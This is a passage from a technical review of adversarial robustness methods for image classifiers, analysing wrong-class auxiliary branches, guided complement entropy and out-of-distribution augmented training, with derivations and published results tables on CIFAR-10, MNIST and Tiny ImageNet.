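Apart from the constant, this is the true-class term of forward KL with $\bar y$ in place of $y$. Training a branch with the true-class term alone therefore treats the true label as a complementary label, so the branch is trained to predict that an image of a dog is not a dog.

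The uniform assumption is questionable when people choose the labels, because they may prefer some wrong classes to others. Yu and colleagues allowed for unequal probabilities, and *Learning with Complementary Labels Revisited* (2023) replaces the assumption with a different one. For an auxiliary branch, the assumption holds exactly, since the developer knows the true class and sets the target. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (2019) considers images with several complementary labels, each ruling out a different class. The target $u$ amounts to using all K−1 complementary labels at once, which leaves out only the true class.

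## What a branch with a uniform wrong-class target learns

Work on complementary labels showed that a network can learn the true classes from wrong labels alone. An auxiliary branch whose target is uniform over the wrong classes could therefore become a second classifier instead of absorbing non-robust features as intended. Searches have found no published experiment that trains a separate branch on exactly this target, so predictions about its behaviour must rely on analysis of the loss and experiments on related designs.

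### The plain algorithm

The network has a shared feature extractor $g$, which turns an image into a list of numbers, and two small classifiers, or heads, that read those numbers. The main head returns the probabilities $p$ and the auxiliary head returns $q$. One training step goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of images $x$ with labels $y$, and run PGD against the main head's loss to get adversarial examples $x'$.
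2. Compute the shared features $g(x')$ and pass them to both heads.
3. Compute the main loss, $-\log p_y$, and the auxiliary loss, $\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)$.
4. Update the extractor and both heads to reduce the main loss plus $\lambda$ times the auxiliary loss.

After training, the developer deletes the auxiliary head. The prediction never depended on it, so accuracy stays the same. When the attack targets only the main head, the branch can affect the finished classifier only by changing the shared weights during training.

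### The optimum under forward KL

Let $P(j|x)$ be the probability that an image $x$ belongs to class $j$. The true label varies for an ambiguous image, and so does the target. Averaging the auxiliary loss over the possible labels gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y}\big[\mathrm{KL}(u\,\|\,q)\big] = -\log(K-1) - \sum_{j} t_j \log q_j, \qquad t_j = \sum_{y\ne j}\frac{P(y|x)}{K-1} = \frac{1-P(j|x)}{K-1}$$

The numbers $t_j$ sum to 1, so the last sum is a cross-entropy, which is lowest when the prediction equals the target. The best output for the branch is therefore

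$$q_j^* = \frac{1-P(j|x)}{K-1}$$

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* (2022) gives the same expression for the probability that a randomly chosen wrong label is $j$. Solving for the class probability gives $P(j|x) = 1-(K-1)\,q_j^*$, so the branch's best output determines every class probability, and the most likely class has the lowest output. For example, if a blurry photograph has a 70% chance of showing a dog, 20% a cat and 10% a deer, the best output with ten classes is 0.033 for "dog", 0.089 for "cat", 0.1 for "deer" and 0.111 for each of the other seven.

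The derivation also holds if $x$ stands for a set of features rather than the whole image. Adding a feature lowers the branch's best possible loss exactly when it changes the class probabilities for some images, and it then also lowers an ordinary classifier's best possible loss. This holds whether or not a small perturbation can reverse the feature. Ilyas and colleagues point out that, in ordinary training, even a feature negatively correlated with the label is useful once its sign is flipped.

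With two classes, the wrong-class target is the flipped label, and the branch is an ordinary classifier with the class names swapped. A target of 0.5 for each class would have a different effect. *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data* (2021) shows in a two-class analysis that adversarial training on unrelated images with this target shrinks the weights on non-robust features toward zero.

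With more classes, the auxiliary head can get close to its target by reversing the signs of the main head's logits. Suppose the main head gives "dog" a logit of 5 and the other nine classes 0, so the probability of "dog" is 0.943. Reversing the signs gives "dog" a logit of −5, which lowers its probability to 0.0007 and gives the other nine classes 0.111 each. These probabilities almost exactly match $u$, and the auxiliary head uses the same features as the main head to produce them.

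The branch gets a weaker training signal than an ordinary classifier. With ten classes, going from a uniform guess to perfect knowledge of the class lowers the ordinary loss from 2.303 to 0, but the auxiliary loss only from 0.105 to 0. At a uniform guess over $K$ classes, the gradient on the auxiliary logits is $-1/(K-1)$ times the ordinary one.

At least at the start of training, the branch weakly pushes the extractor toward ordinary classification features, even though its head learns weights of the opposite sign to the main head's. If both heads are linear, start with zero weights and see the same images, and $\lambda$ is 1, the first update gives the auxiliary head −1/9 of the main head's weights. The gradient that it then sends back to the shared features contains the factor −1/9 twice, so it points the same way as the main head's gradient and is 1/81 as large.

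Any preference for non-robust features must therefore come from something other than the loss: the inputs, the path of the gradient, or the architecture.

### Clean or adversarial inputs

To see how the inputs matter, suppose each image has one robust feature, which always indicates the true class, and one non-robust feature, which indicates the true class on clean images but a random wrong class after a successful attack. On clean images, either feature alone can bring the auxiliary loss to zero, so the loss doesn't favor one over the other.

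On attacked images, the robust feature is still enough to lower the loss from 0.1054 to zero, but the non-robust feature is nearly useless. If the non-robust feature indicates "cat", the branch can infer only that the image is not a cat, and the other nine classes remain equally likely. By the formula for the optimum, the best output is then 0.111 for "cat" and 0.099 for each of the others, which lowers the loss only to 0.1047. Training the branch on adversarial examples therefore favours the robust features, which is the opposite of the design's purpose.

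The result depends on how the attack chooses the wrong class. If it pushed every dog image toward "cat", every cat image toward "frog" and so on, with a different target for each class, the non-robust feature would identify the true class and be as useful as the robust one. Real attacks probably fall between this fixed mapping and a uniformly random choice, since some pairs of classes are easier to confuse than others.

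Training pushes a branch much harder toward the non-robust feature if the branch's target is the particular wrong class that the attack produced. *Decoder-free Robustness Disentanglement without (Additional) Supervision* (2020) builds on this idea by training separate robust and non-robust representations with different labels. It keeps both representations and combines them to preserve clean accuracy.

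As the main branch becomes robust during adversarial training, the examples generated against it probably contain fewer non-robust features for an auxiliary branch to learn. Ilyas and colleagues repeated their relabelling experiment with perturbations made against an adversarially trained network. New networks trained on these images reached 25.2% test accuracy when the target classes were random and 5.8% when a fixed rule chose them, far below the original results.

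Developers can also send different inputs to the two heads. *Auxiliary Training* trains its primary classifier on clean images and its auxiliary classifiers on corrupted ones. The opposite arrangement makes more sense for absorbing non-robust features. The main head would train on adversarial examples and learn to ignore these features, while the auxiliary head would train on clean images, where the features are still informative.

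### Where the auxiliary gradient goes

The simplest option is to stop the auxiliary gradient before it reaches the shared extractor. The main branch then trains as it would without the auxiliary head. The head only measures what information the features contain and can't improve the classifier.

If the auxiliary head's gradient reaches the shared extractor, in most cases it trains the shared features for the same classification task as the main head. Reversing the gradient's sign at the extractor would instead make those features less useful to the auxiliary head. But that head can use every feature that predicts the label, so the reversal would push the extractor to remove class information in general, including the robust features that the main head needs.

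A loss that rewards wrong answers can interfere badly with a shared network. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation*, Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained an amplified copy of the features simply to maximize the loss on the true class. Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 11.19%, compared with 84.37% for their full method. Their loss has no lower bound, and the amplified copy uses the same final classifier as the normal one. Forward KL toward $u$ has a minimum of zero and is applied to a separate head, so a collapse is less likely.

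The choice of attack also affects what the branch learns. *Inducing Data Amplification Using Auxiliary Datasets in Adversarial Training* (2022) analyses a network with a shared extractor and an auxiliary task from a second dataset. The model has one robust feature and many weak non-robust ones, and adversarial training gives the non-robust ones zero weight. When the auxiliary task also uses adversarial training, its gradient helps to suppress those features through the shared extractor. A wrong-class branch might do the same if the developer also generated attacks against its loss. That might improve robustness, but the branch would then suppress the non-robust features instead of absorbing them.

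### Where the branch attaches and what keeps it separate

A branch that attaches early shares only a few layers with the main branch, so its gradient can update only a small part of the network. It may also identify the true class more easily. *FACM* (2022) puts auxiliary classifiers on intermediate layers and argues that an adversarial example mainly misleads the last layer, while earlier layers still contain effective features of the original class. This analysis concerns attacks on the full network, and an attacker who also targeted the intermediate classifiers might well fool them. But when an attack targets only the main head, attaching a wrong-class branch early would make it easier for the branch to reach its target using true-class features.

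Nothing in the plain algorithm stops the two heads from using the same features. *Exploring Robust Features for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (2023) adds separate encoders for robust features, non-robust features, and features specific to clean or attacked images. It trains the robust features of an image and its adversarial version to be as similar as possible. It also trains a discriminator, a small network, to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. The robust and non-robust encoders are trained to make the discriminator fail, while the third encoder is trained to help it succeed. The separation therefore comes from the encoders and their losses, and a wrong-class target on one of them would be only a small part of the design.

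### Why training might still separate the features

The argument from the optimum describes the best possible branch, but a real network has limited capacity and stops training before it has used every informative feature. *Understanding (Non-)Robust Feature Disentanglement and the Relationship Between Low- and High-Dimensional Adversarial Attacks* (Wang and Horne, 2020) reports a stage in training at which networks begin to rely heavily on non-robust features to raise their clean accuracy. Two branches that learn at different speeds could therefore end up with different features, even if their losses reward the same ones.

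When Crawford and colleagues repeated the fixed-rule relabelling experiment, they found that networks also learn non-robust features they don't strictly need. A branch trained on attacked images might learn such features too, although the simplified calculation shows almost no reason why it would.

The most plausible version sends adversarial examples to the main head and clean images to the auxiliary head. Robust features don't always determine the class of a real photograph, so non-robust features add information. The main head can't rely on them under attack, but the auxiliary head can, so it would probably use them more.

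This is a good reason to expect some difference between the branches, but it doesn't depend on the wrong-class target. An auxiliary head trained on the true labels of clean images would be under the same pressure, with a much stronger gradient. Either head would also push the extractor to keep features that an attacker can manipulate, which the main head would still have to learn to ignore.

Training the same network twice, with the true label as the auxiliary target in one run and $u$ in the other, could separate the two explanations. The weights $\lambda$ would have to differ so that the auxiliary gradients were of similar size. If the main head had the same accuracy in both runs, on clean images and under AutoAttack, the wrong-class target would make no difference. A third run with the auxiliary gradient stopped would show whether the branch helps at all.

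### The nearest published test

*Adversarial Training with Complementary Labels* comes closest to testing wrong-class targets under attack. Each training image has one label, chosen at random from the K−1 wrong classes. The network must learn from these labels to predict the true class of both clean and attacked images, and the training losses are designed for that purpose. The network has no auxiliary branch. The paper tests seven such losses, using each one both to generate the attacks and to train the network.

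On CIFAR-10, all seven failed, with clean accuracy between 11% and 15%. The loss of Yu and colleagues did best. It has the same training target as a branch with randomly drawn wrong labels, but it first converts the network's output into a prediction of the wrong label. On handwritten digits, a much easier dataset, the same loss reached 97.22% clean accuracy and 85.41% under AutoAttack.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results for a ResNet-18 at a bound of 8/255.

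| Training method | Clean | PGD-20 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with true labels | 78.10% | 47.35% | 43.47% |
| Best direct use of wrong labels | 15.41% | 13.58% | 12.94% |
| Two stages | 64.98% | 42.48% | 38.89% |
| Gradual attacks | 65.88% | 43.29% | 40.28% |

The two-stage method first trains a network without attacks to learn the true classes from wrong labels, relabels the training images with that network's predictions, and then trains a second network adversarially on the new labels. The gradual method slowly increases the perturbation bound from zero and, over time, comes to use the network's own predictions to generate attacks. Both methods show that wrong labels contain enough information to train a fairly robust classifier, so a branch trained on wrong classes can learn robust features as well as non-robust ones.

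The failures are weaker evidence about a branch that uses $u$. An attack based on one wrong label raises that class's probability but may do little to lower the true class's. The training gradients also varied widely in direction between images and nearly vanished before reaching the first layer. For a standard family of losses, the paper proves that the attack problem matches the ordinary one if the attacker averages over all possible wrong labels, but not if each image has only one label. The target $u$ includes all the wrong labels at once. A developer who knows the true class can also generate attacks in the ordinary way.

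### Whether the features are separable

Even a well-designed branch can absorb non-robust features only if they can be separated from robust ones. The clearest case of separation comes from artificial data. In *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, Elimadi (2026) trained a small network to reconstruct 100 input features from 20 internal dimensions. He made 30 of the features strong and 70 weak, and treated the weak ones as non-robust because a small perturbation can erase them. Adversarial training dropped exactly those 70 at all four settings he tried, while ordinary training dropped none at two of them.

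The features in this model are independent by construction, and the network reconstructs them instead of predicting a class, so the result may not carry over to photographs. It also gives little support for adding a branch, because adversarial training discarded the weak features without one.

In *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, Kim, Lee and Ro (2022) tried to divide the last convolutional layer of a network adversarially trained on real images. They adjusted the noise added to each channel to find how much it could tolerate while the network still predicted the right class. They called channels with a high tolerance robust and the rest non-robust. On CIFAR-10, the accuracy of a VGG-16 network under PGD was 44.71% with all its channels, 99.38% with only the robust ones and 20.64% with only the non-robust ones.

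The method reached 99.38% by using each image's true label to choose the channels. A deployed classifier doesn't have that label, so the result doesn't demonstrate nearly perfect robustness in practice. On clean images too, the selected channels scored 99.87%, far above the full network's 79.73%. The experiment shows that some channels support the right answer much better than others, but not how a network could find them without the label.

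Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, give evidence that robust and non-robust features overlap. They trained a classifier on relabelled adversarial examples so that it would learn only non-robust features. They then made a test set in which only robust features should be useful. For each original test image, they took a different, random image and altered it until a robust network's internal features for the two images matched. The classifier scored better than chance on these altered images, which it should not have done if non-robust features were unrelated to robust ones.

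On CIFAR-10, where chance is 10%, it scored between 21.4% and 23.4% on test sets made with robust networks of different strengths. Leaked robust features could explain some of this accuracy, so Springer and colleagues also tested a classifier trained with the fixed relabelling rule, whose score robust features would lower. It scored 11.1% to 14.3% on CIFAR-10, only slightly above chance, but 21.8% to 24.4% on a nine-class version of ImageNet, where chance is 11.1%.

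Springer and colleagues suggest that a non-robust feature may respond to a small part of a larger pattern, such as the texture of a dog's nose, while a robust feature responds to the shape of the whole dog. Removing the small part from the main branch could then weaken the robust feature too. The experiment shows only that some non-robust features are not independent of the robust ones, and the accuracies are low enough that many others may be.

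### Non-robust features that mislead on clean images

In the cases so far, the non-robust features pointed to the true class until an attacker intervened. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes cases in which these features seem to point to a wrong class on unmodified photographs. Zhang and colleagues compared an ordinary network with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. For the ResNet-50 architecture, the robust network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 2,140 images (4.28%), which they call jammed. The reverse happened on 5,002 images (10.00%). Across 17 robust networks, the jammed share ranged from 3.1% to 5.3%.

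They then removed fine detail from the images with a filter. The ordinary network now labelled 31.8% of the jammed images correctly, but it mislabelled 14.9% of the images that both networks had originally got right. The first figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the ordinary network gets every jammed image wrong by definition, so any change to the images can only raise its score. Two networks with different random errors would also disagree in this way on some images.

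Another experiment is more informative about separation. Zhang and colleagues moved the fine detail of a jammed image onto an image that both networks classified correctly. The ordinary network gave the new image the jammed image's wrong class in only 0.17% of random pairs. When they split a jammed image and recombined its own parts, the wrong prediction remained in 99.9% of cases. The fine detail therefore seems to mislead the network only in combination with the rest of its own image, so an auxiliary branch could not absorb it by learning to recognise a fixed set of textures.

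The jammed images also differ between networks, with little overlap between architectures. Cropping 2% of the image removed 738 of the 2,140 jammed images from the set and added 873 new ones. A developer therefore could not simply list the jammed images and treat them specially in training.

These counts show how much accuracy a better division of features might recover. The ordinary ResNet-50 classifies 76.15% of the images correctly and the robust one 70.4%, but at least one of them is correct on 80.4%. To get near that figure, a system would need both sets of features at inference and a way to choose between them, so it would have to keep the auxiliary branch.

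## Guided complement entropy

Chen and colleagues proposed guided complement entropy (GCE) in 2019 as a replacement for cross-entropy in the main classifier. Like the uniform wrong-class target, GCE makes the wrong classes equally likely, but it gives the true class nearly all of the probability instead of none. It uses no auxiliary branch, so there is no separate output that could absorb non-robust features. GCE is still relevant to the branch designs because it shows how much robustness comes from equalizing the wrong-class probabilities alone.

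### The loss

For one image, the loss is

$$L_{\text{GCE}} = -\,p_y^{\alpha}\,h, \qquad h = \frac{H(\hat p)}{\log(K-1)}$$

Here $H(\hat p)$ is the complement entropy, the entropy of the renormalised wrong-class probabilities. Dividing it by its maximum keeps $h$ between 0 and 1 for any number of classes. The guiding factor is $p_y^\alpha$. The loss approaches its minimum of −1 when the true class has almost all the probability and the wrong classes share the rest equally. The formula printed in the paper has the opposite sign, which would reward the opposite behaviour, but the paper's explanation and plots fit the version above.

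Guided complement entropy (GCE) developed from complement objective training. Chen and colleagues suspected that the gradients of that method's two losses conflict, so they combined both aims in one loss, which also removes the need for a second update.

With $\alpha = 1/3$, the three example predictions for the dog photograph have losses of −0.464 (undecided), −0.965 (confident and right) and −0.102 (confident and wrong). Complement entropy alone gives the first two the same loss.

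The exponent $\alpha$ can be neither too large nor too small. With three classes and $\alpha = 1/10$, a network that gives every class a probability of 1/3 already has a loss of −0.90, so learning the right answer lowers the loss only a little. The same output has a loss of −0.69 with $\alpha = 1/3$ and −0.33 with $\alpha = 1$. Chen and colleagues used 1/3 in their robustness tests.

### The gradient early and late in training

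Differentiating the loss gives, for the true-class logit and for the logit of each wrong class $k$,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y} = -\alpha\,p_y^{\alpha}(1-p_y)\,h$$

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_k} = p_y^{\alpha}\left[\alpha\,h\,p_k + \frac{\hat p_k\big(\log \hat p_k + H(\hat p)\big)}{\log(K-1)}\right]$$

Cross-entropy has a gradient of $-(1-p_y)$ on the true-class logit. GCE multiplies this by $\alpha\,p_y^\alpha h$, which is never more than $\alpha$. At the start of training on ten classes, when every probability is about 0.1, the gradient is −0.139 under GCE and −0.9 under cross-entropy. For the confident wrong prediction, the GCE gradient is −0.031, about 1/29 of the cross-entropy gradient.

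Chen and colleagues intended this, arguing that training need not weight an image heavily while the network is still unsure of it, and should flatten the probabilities of the wrong classes more strongly as the network improves. With $\alpha = 1/3$ the effect is moderate, since the guiding factor roughly doubles, from 0.46 to 0.97, as $p_y$ rises from 0.1 to 0.9.

The larger difference from cross-entropy appears late in training. As $p_y$ approaches 1, the gradient on the true-class logit vanishes, but the second term in the brackets depends only on how the remaining probability is split among the wrong classes. If the true class, "dog", has a probability of 0.999 and "cat" has 91% of the rest, the gradient on the "cat" logit is 0.0009 under cross-entropy and 0.162 under GCE. Once the network classifies most training images confidently, GCE mainly equalises the wrong-class logits.

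### What an attack needs

Chen and colleagues expect GCE to make models more robust because it widens the margin between the probability of the true class and those of the wrong classes. They had already suggested in their paper on complement objective training that flattening the probabilities of the wrong classes leaves none likely enough to "challenge" the true one. An attacker would then have no easy direction in which to push the image.

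There is some evidence that attacks use such a head start. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Probabilistically Compact Loss with Logit Constraints*, raised the size of the perturbation in small steps and recorded which class each newly successful attack moved the image to. On CIFAR-10, most of these attacks moved the image to the wrong class that had been most likely on the clean image.

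Flattening the wrong-class probabilities does remove this head start. If "dog" has a probability of 0.9, "cat" has 0.09 and the other eight classes share the rest, the "dog" logit is 2.30 above the "cat" logit. If all nine wrong classes share the remaining 0.1 equally, the "dog" logit is 4.39 above each of theirs.

But an attack succeeds when it closes the gap to any one wrong class, and the size of the gap is only half of what matters. If the logits change roughly linearly with the pixels, an attacker who can change each pixel by $\varepsilon$ succeeds when, for some wrong class $k$,

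$$z_y - z_k < \varepsilon\,\lVert \nabla_x (z_y - z_k)\rVert_1$$

The right-hand side is the most the attacker can change the gap. Li and colleagues derive a similar condition for perturbations measured by Euclidean distance. GCE can increase the left-hand side, but it does not limit the right. Doubling all of a network's logits could make it look far more confident, but the same perturbations would still fool it because both sides would double.

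Making the wrong-class logits equal also doesn't stop an attacker from lowering the true-class logit, which narrows its gaps to all nine wrong-class logits at once. Most attacks on the networks that Chyou and colleagues trained this way worked by lowering the true-class logit.

The "no easy direction" argument is more convincing for a single step. An attack on cross-entropy follows the gradient

$$\nabla_x L = \sum_{k\ne y} p_k\,\nabla_x (z_k - z_y)$$

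When the wrong classes are equally likely, this sum is proportional to the average of the directions toward each of them. Those directions can partly cancel, so one large step along the average may fail even though a step toward "cat" would have worked. In a multi-step attack, once one wrong class becomes more likely than the others, its weight in the sum grows and later steps favour it. PGD usually starts from a random point near the image, which may break the tie before the first step.

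An attacker can also avoid the average by using a margin loss, which compares the true class with only the strongest wrong class. Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, name this as one of the two standard losses for PGD, along with cross-entropy. A targeted attack can go further and try every wrong class in turn. GCE should therefore help much more against one-step attacks than against good multi-step ones.

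### Accuracy on clean images

Chen and colleagues trained standard networks with GCE instead of cross-entropy and left the rest of the training unchanged. They used LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, for the handwritten digits of MNIST, ResNet-56 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and ResNet-50 for Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. The table shows clean accuracy, calculated from their error rates.

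| Loss | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 99.20% | 92.01% | 68.10% | 60.46% |
| GCE, $\alpha = 1/2$ | 99.39% | 90.82% | 59.41% | 56.64% |
| GCE, $\alpha = 1/3$ | 99.33% | 92.82% | 68.25% | 61.44% |
| GCE, $\alpha = 1/5$ | 99.32% | 93.09% | 68.52% | 61.74% |

With a suitable exponent, GCE doesn't reduce clean accuracy and may raise it by up to about a point. The paper's advertised 10.14% improvement on CIFAR-10 is the relative reduction in errors, from 7.99% to 7.18%. With $\alpha = 1/2$, accuracy on CIFAR-100 drops by almost nine points, possibly because a larger exponent leaves very little gradient on images whose true class has a low probability.

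These networks were not adversarially trained, so their good clean accuracy doesn't show that GCE can restore the accuracy lost in adversarial training.

### Attacks on networks without adversarial training

The next table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation bound of 0.04 (about 10/255) for pixels scaled from 0 to 1. The basic iterative method takes several steps from the clean image, and the momentum method also accumulates gradients between steps. Carlini–Wagner has no fixed bound and searches for the smallest perturbation that causes a misclassification.

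| Attack | Steps | Cross-entropy | Complement objective training | GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign | 1 | 14.76% | 33.62% | 41.22% |
| Basic iterative | 10 | 0.25% | 7.49% | 19.59% |
| Momentum iterative | 40 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 15.44% |
| PGD | 40 | 0.0% | not reported | 5.91% |
| Carlini–Wagner | up to 1,000 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.8% |

GCE did best against every attack, but it lost most of its robustness as the attacks improved. Its accuracy under PGD fell to 1.89% at a larger bound of 0.12 and 1.66% at 0.2. On CIFAR-100 its accuracy was 2.94% at 0.04, and on Tiny ImageNet it was 9.52%, while cross-entropy scored practically zero on both.

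Several results suggest gradient masking. On MNIST, 25.6% of images survived the Carlini–Wagner attack, although an attack with no limit on the perturbation should be able to change nearly any prediction. At a bound of 0.3 on MNIST, the GCE network kept 38.78% accuracy under the momentum method but only 2.22% under PGD, though both attacks took 40 steps. Raising the bound from 0.2 to 0.3 lowered accuracy under the momentum method by only about one point, so that attack was probably getting stuck. PGD may have done better because of its random start, but differences in step size could also contribute. On CIFAR-10 at a bound of 0.2, the momentum method did slightly worse than a single-step attack, leaving 12.69% of images correctly classified compared with 11.81%.

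The choice of loss may have weakened the attacks further. The paper's formula for the fast gradient sign method uses the gradient of the network's training loss, which for these networks is GCE. An attack can raise that loss by making the probabilities of the wrong classes unequal, but this doesn't cause a misclassification unless one of them exceeds the probability of the true class.

### GCE combined with adversarial training

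In a second set of experiments, Chen and colleagues generated adversarial examples with cross-entropy during training and used GCE only to update the weights. They then attacked the finished networks with PGD on cross-entropy, using 100 steps on MNIST and 40 on CIFAR-10.

| Dataset and bound | Adversarial training with cross-entropy | Adversarial training with GCE |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.3 | 83.67% | 83.85% |
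| CIFAR-10, 0.04 | 41.50% | 41.57% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.08 | 12.93% | 13.16% |

The conference version by Chen and colleagues describes the gain from combining GCE with other defences as "noticeable", but on these figures it is between 0.07 and 0.23 percentage points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of each accuracy is 0.3 to 0.5 points, before allowing for differences between training runs, so the results are compatible with no effect. The paper also gives no clean accuracy for these networks, so it doesn't show whether GCE reduces the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training.

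Ordinary adversarial training kept 41.50% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a perturbation size of 0.04, while GCE without adversarial training kept 5.91%. Most of the apparent robustness from flattening the wrong-class probabilities seems to come from making weak attacks fail, and adversarial training already protects against those attacks.

### Later tests

Searches found no evaluation of GCE under AutoAttack or an attack adapted to GCE. The closest to an independent test comes from Li and colleagues, who were promoting a rival loss. For their main comparison on CIFAR-10, they copied the GCE figures from the 2019 paper, but for larger datasets they trained their own networks using VGG-13, an older convolutional architecture. Their attacks were ten-step PGD and SPSA, which estimates gradients from the network's outputs.

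| Test | CIFAR-100, cross-entropy | CIFAR-100, GCE | Tiny ImageNet, cross-entropy | Tiny ImageNet, GCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40.2% | 64.5% | 38.2% | 32.8% |
| PGD, 0.005 | 11.4% | 24.4% | 11.3% | 8.9% |
| PGD, 0.015 | 0.4% | 9.1% | 0.8% | 1.0% |
| SPSA, 0.015 | 3.9% | 11.5% | 6.3% | 7.3% |

GCE did better than cross-entropy on CIFAR-100, but the cross-entropy network's clean accuracy was suspiciously low, at 40.2% against 68.1% for the ResNet-56 in the original paper. On Tiny ImageNet, GCE lost 5.4 points of clean accuracy and gained almost nothing under attack. Its 1.0% accuracy under PGD at a bound of 0.015 is far below the 9.52% that Chen and colleagues reported at the much larger bound of 0.04, though with a different network. Li and colleagues suggest that GCE works less well with many classes because the true class then has a lower probability, closer to those of the wrong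 classes.

The paper's own loss did much better than GCE under PGD, but its accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 52.6% under PGD to 22.1% under SPSA. A gradient-free attack like SPSA should not be so much stronger than a gradient attack like PGD, so gradient masking may explain part of the loss's lead over GCE.

Li and colleagues also combined GCE with a fast form of adversarial training that uses one-step attacks. Under PGD at 0.3, GCE raised accuracy from 3.2% to 26.8% on MNIST but lowered it from 37.2% to 0.5% on KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters. Under SPSA, GCE lowered accuracy on both datasets.

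Research on label smoothing, which also trains the wrong classes toward equal probabilities, gives another reason for caution. Fu, Chen and Ruan (2020), in *Label Smoothing and Adversarial Robustness*, found that a WideResNet trained with label smoothing on CIFAR-10 reached up to 75% accuracy under PGD but could not withstand attacks transferred from an ordinary network. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) identifies label smoothing as a common cause of gradient masking in several adversarial training defences. The comparison with GCE is imperfect because label smoothing also limits the probability of the true class, which GCE pushes toward 1.

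The 2019 tests are too weak to establish robustness by present standards. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* cites a checklist that calls for adaptive attacks, varied attacks and a check that each attack has converged. Chen and colleagues used varied attacks, but all of them relied on gradients, and the odd MNIST results suggest that some had not converged. The fast gradient sign method is the weakest because it takes only one step. The most informative missing test is a targeted attack that tries each wrong class separately with many random starts, since it would not depend on the average direction that flattening disrupts. This test would be easy to run because Chen and colleagues released their training code and a PGD test.

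## Uniform labels on images from outside the task

Guided complement entropy evens out the wrong-class probabilities on the task's own images. A related method, out-of-distribution data augmented training (OAT), evens out all the probabilities, but only on extra images that belong to none of the classes. These could be photographs of house numbers for a network that classifies animals and vehicles. In *Removing Undesirable Feature Contributions Using Out-of-Distribution Data*, Saehyung Lee and colleagues add such images to adversarial training and give each one a uniform label, with a probability of 1/K for each of the K classes. OAT is meant to keep the network from relying on non-robust features that the extra images share with the task's images. Naseer and colleagues had found some evidence of such sharing in 2019, when perturbations learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled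 classifiers of ordinary photographs.

Images from outside the task have no true class among the task's labels, so the uniform label doesn't need to exclude one as a wrong-class target does. OAT has no auxiliary branch and applies the uniform label to the main output. Training therefore suppresses the shared features in the whole network instead of collecting them in a separate output.

With $v$ for the uniform label and $x_o$ for an outside image, the training loss is

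$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\, y\big)\Big] + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_{x_o}\Big[\max_{\delta} L\big(f_\theta(x_o+\delta),\, v\big)\Big]$$

Each batch is half real images and half outside images, and the weight $\alpha$ is usually 1. Augustin and colleagues had proposed practically the same procedure in 2020, but they wanted to make networks less overconfident on unfamiliar images.

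### The toy model

Lee and colleagues justify the uniform label with a model that has two classes, one robust feature $z_1$ and $d$ non-robust features $z_2, \dots, z_{d+1}$. On a real image with label $y = \pm 1$, the robust feature has mean $y$ and each non-robust feature has mean $\eta y$. On an outside image, the robust feature has mean zero because the image shows neither class, but the non-robust features have mean $\eta q$, where $q$ is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. For example, a photograph of a house number might contain a faint texture that the network associates with dogs.

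The classifier gives the class $+1$ a probability of $\sigma(w\cdot z)$, where $\sigma(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. It starts with a weight of zero on the robust feature and $1/d$ on each non-robust one, which makes it accurate on clean images but easy to attack. The feature extractor stays fixed, so training changes only these weights.

The uniform label is 1/2 for each class, so the attack can raise the loss by making the prediction more confident in either direction. The gradient of the loss with respect to feature $z_k$ is $w_k(\sigma(w\cdot z) - \tfrac12)$. With many non-robust features, $w\cdot z$ nearly always has the same sign as $q$, so the attack shifts each one by $\lambda q$, and their mean becomes $(\eta+\lambda)q$. The attack strengthens whatever the non-robust features already indicate, unlike in ordinary adversarial training.

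The network is now confident, with an output near 1 if $q = 1$ and near 0 if $q = -1$, so $\sigma(w\cdot\bar z) - \tfrac12$ is about $q/2$, where $\bar z$ stands for the attacked features. The expected gradient on a non-robust weight is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\bar z_k\big(\sigma(w\cdot\bar z)-\tfrac12\big)\Big] \approx \mathbb{E}\Big[(\eta+\lambda)\,q\cdot\frac{q}{2}\Big] = \frac{\eta+\lambda}{2}$$

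This is positive, so gradient descent lowers the weight. Once all the weights reach zero, the output is 1/2 for every image and the gradient is zero.

The robust feature is unrelated to $q$, and the attack doesn't move it while its weight is zero, so its expected gradient is zero at that point. Once the network has learned to use the feature, with $w_1 > 0$, the attack adds $\lambda q$ to it as well. This creates a correlation between the robust feature and the network's confident output, and the gradient on $w_1$ becomes $\lambda/2$. With $\eta = 0.5$ and $\lambda = 0.8$, the gradient is 0.65 on each non-robust weight and 0.40 on the robust one. Outside images therefore weaken the robust feature too, but more slowly, and the difference in speed depends on $\eta$.

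Training only on outside images would produce a network that gives every image a probability of 1/2, so training on the real task has to restore the robust weight. When all the weights are close to zero, outside images produce almost no gradient because the output already matches their label. On a real image, the robust feature has mean $(1-\lambda)y$ after the attack, so the gradient on $w_1$ is about $-(1-\lambda)/2$, which raises the weight if $\lambda < 1$. The non-robust features have mean $(\eta-\lambda)y$ after the attack. If $\lambda > \eta$, they point to the wrong class, so real images, like outside images, keep the weights on these features low.

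In this model, adversarial training on enough real images would therefore suppress the non-robust features without any outside images. The outside images only add more data for the same purpose, which helps because adversarial training needs more data than ordinary training. But if $\alpha$ is too large, they can also suppress the robust feature.

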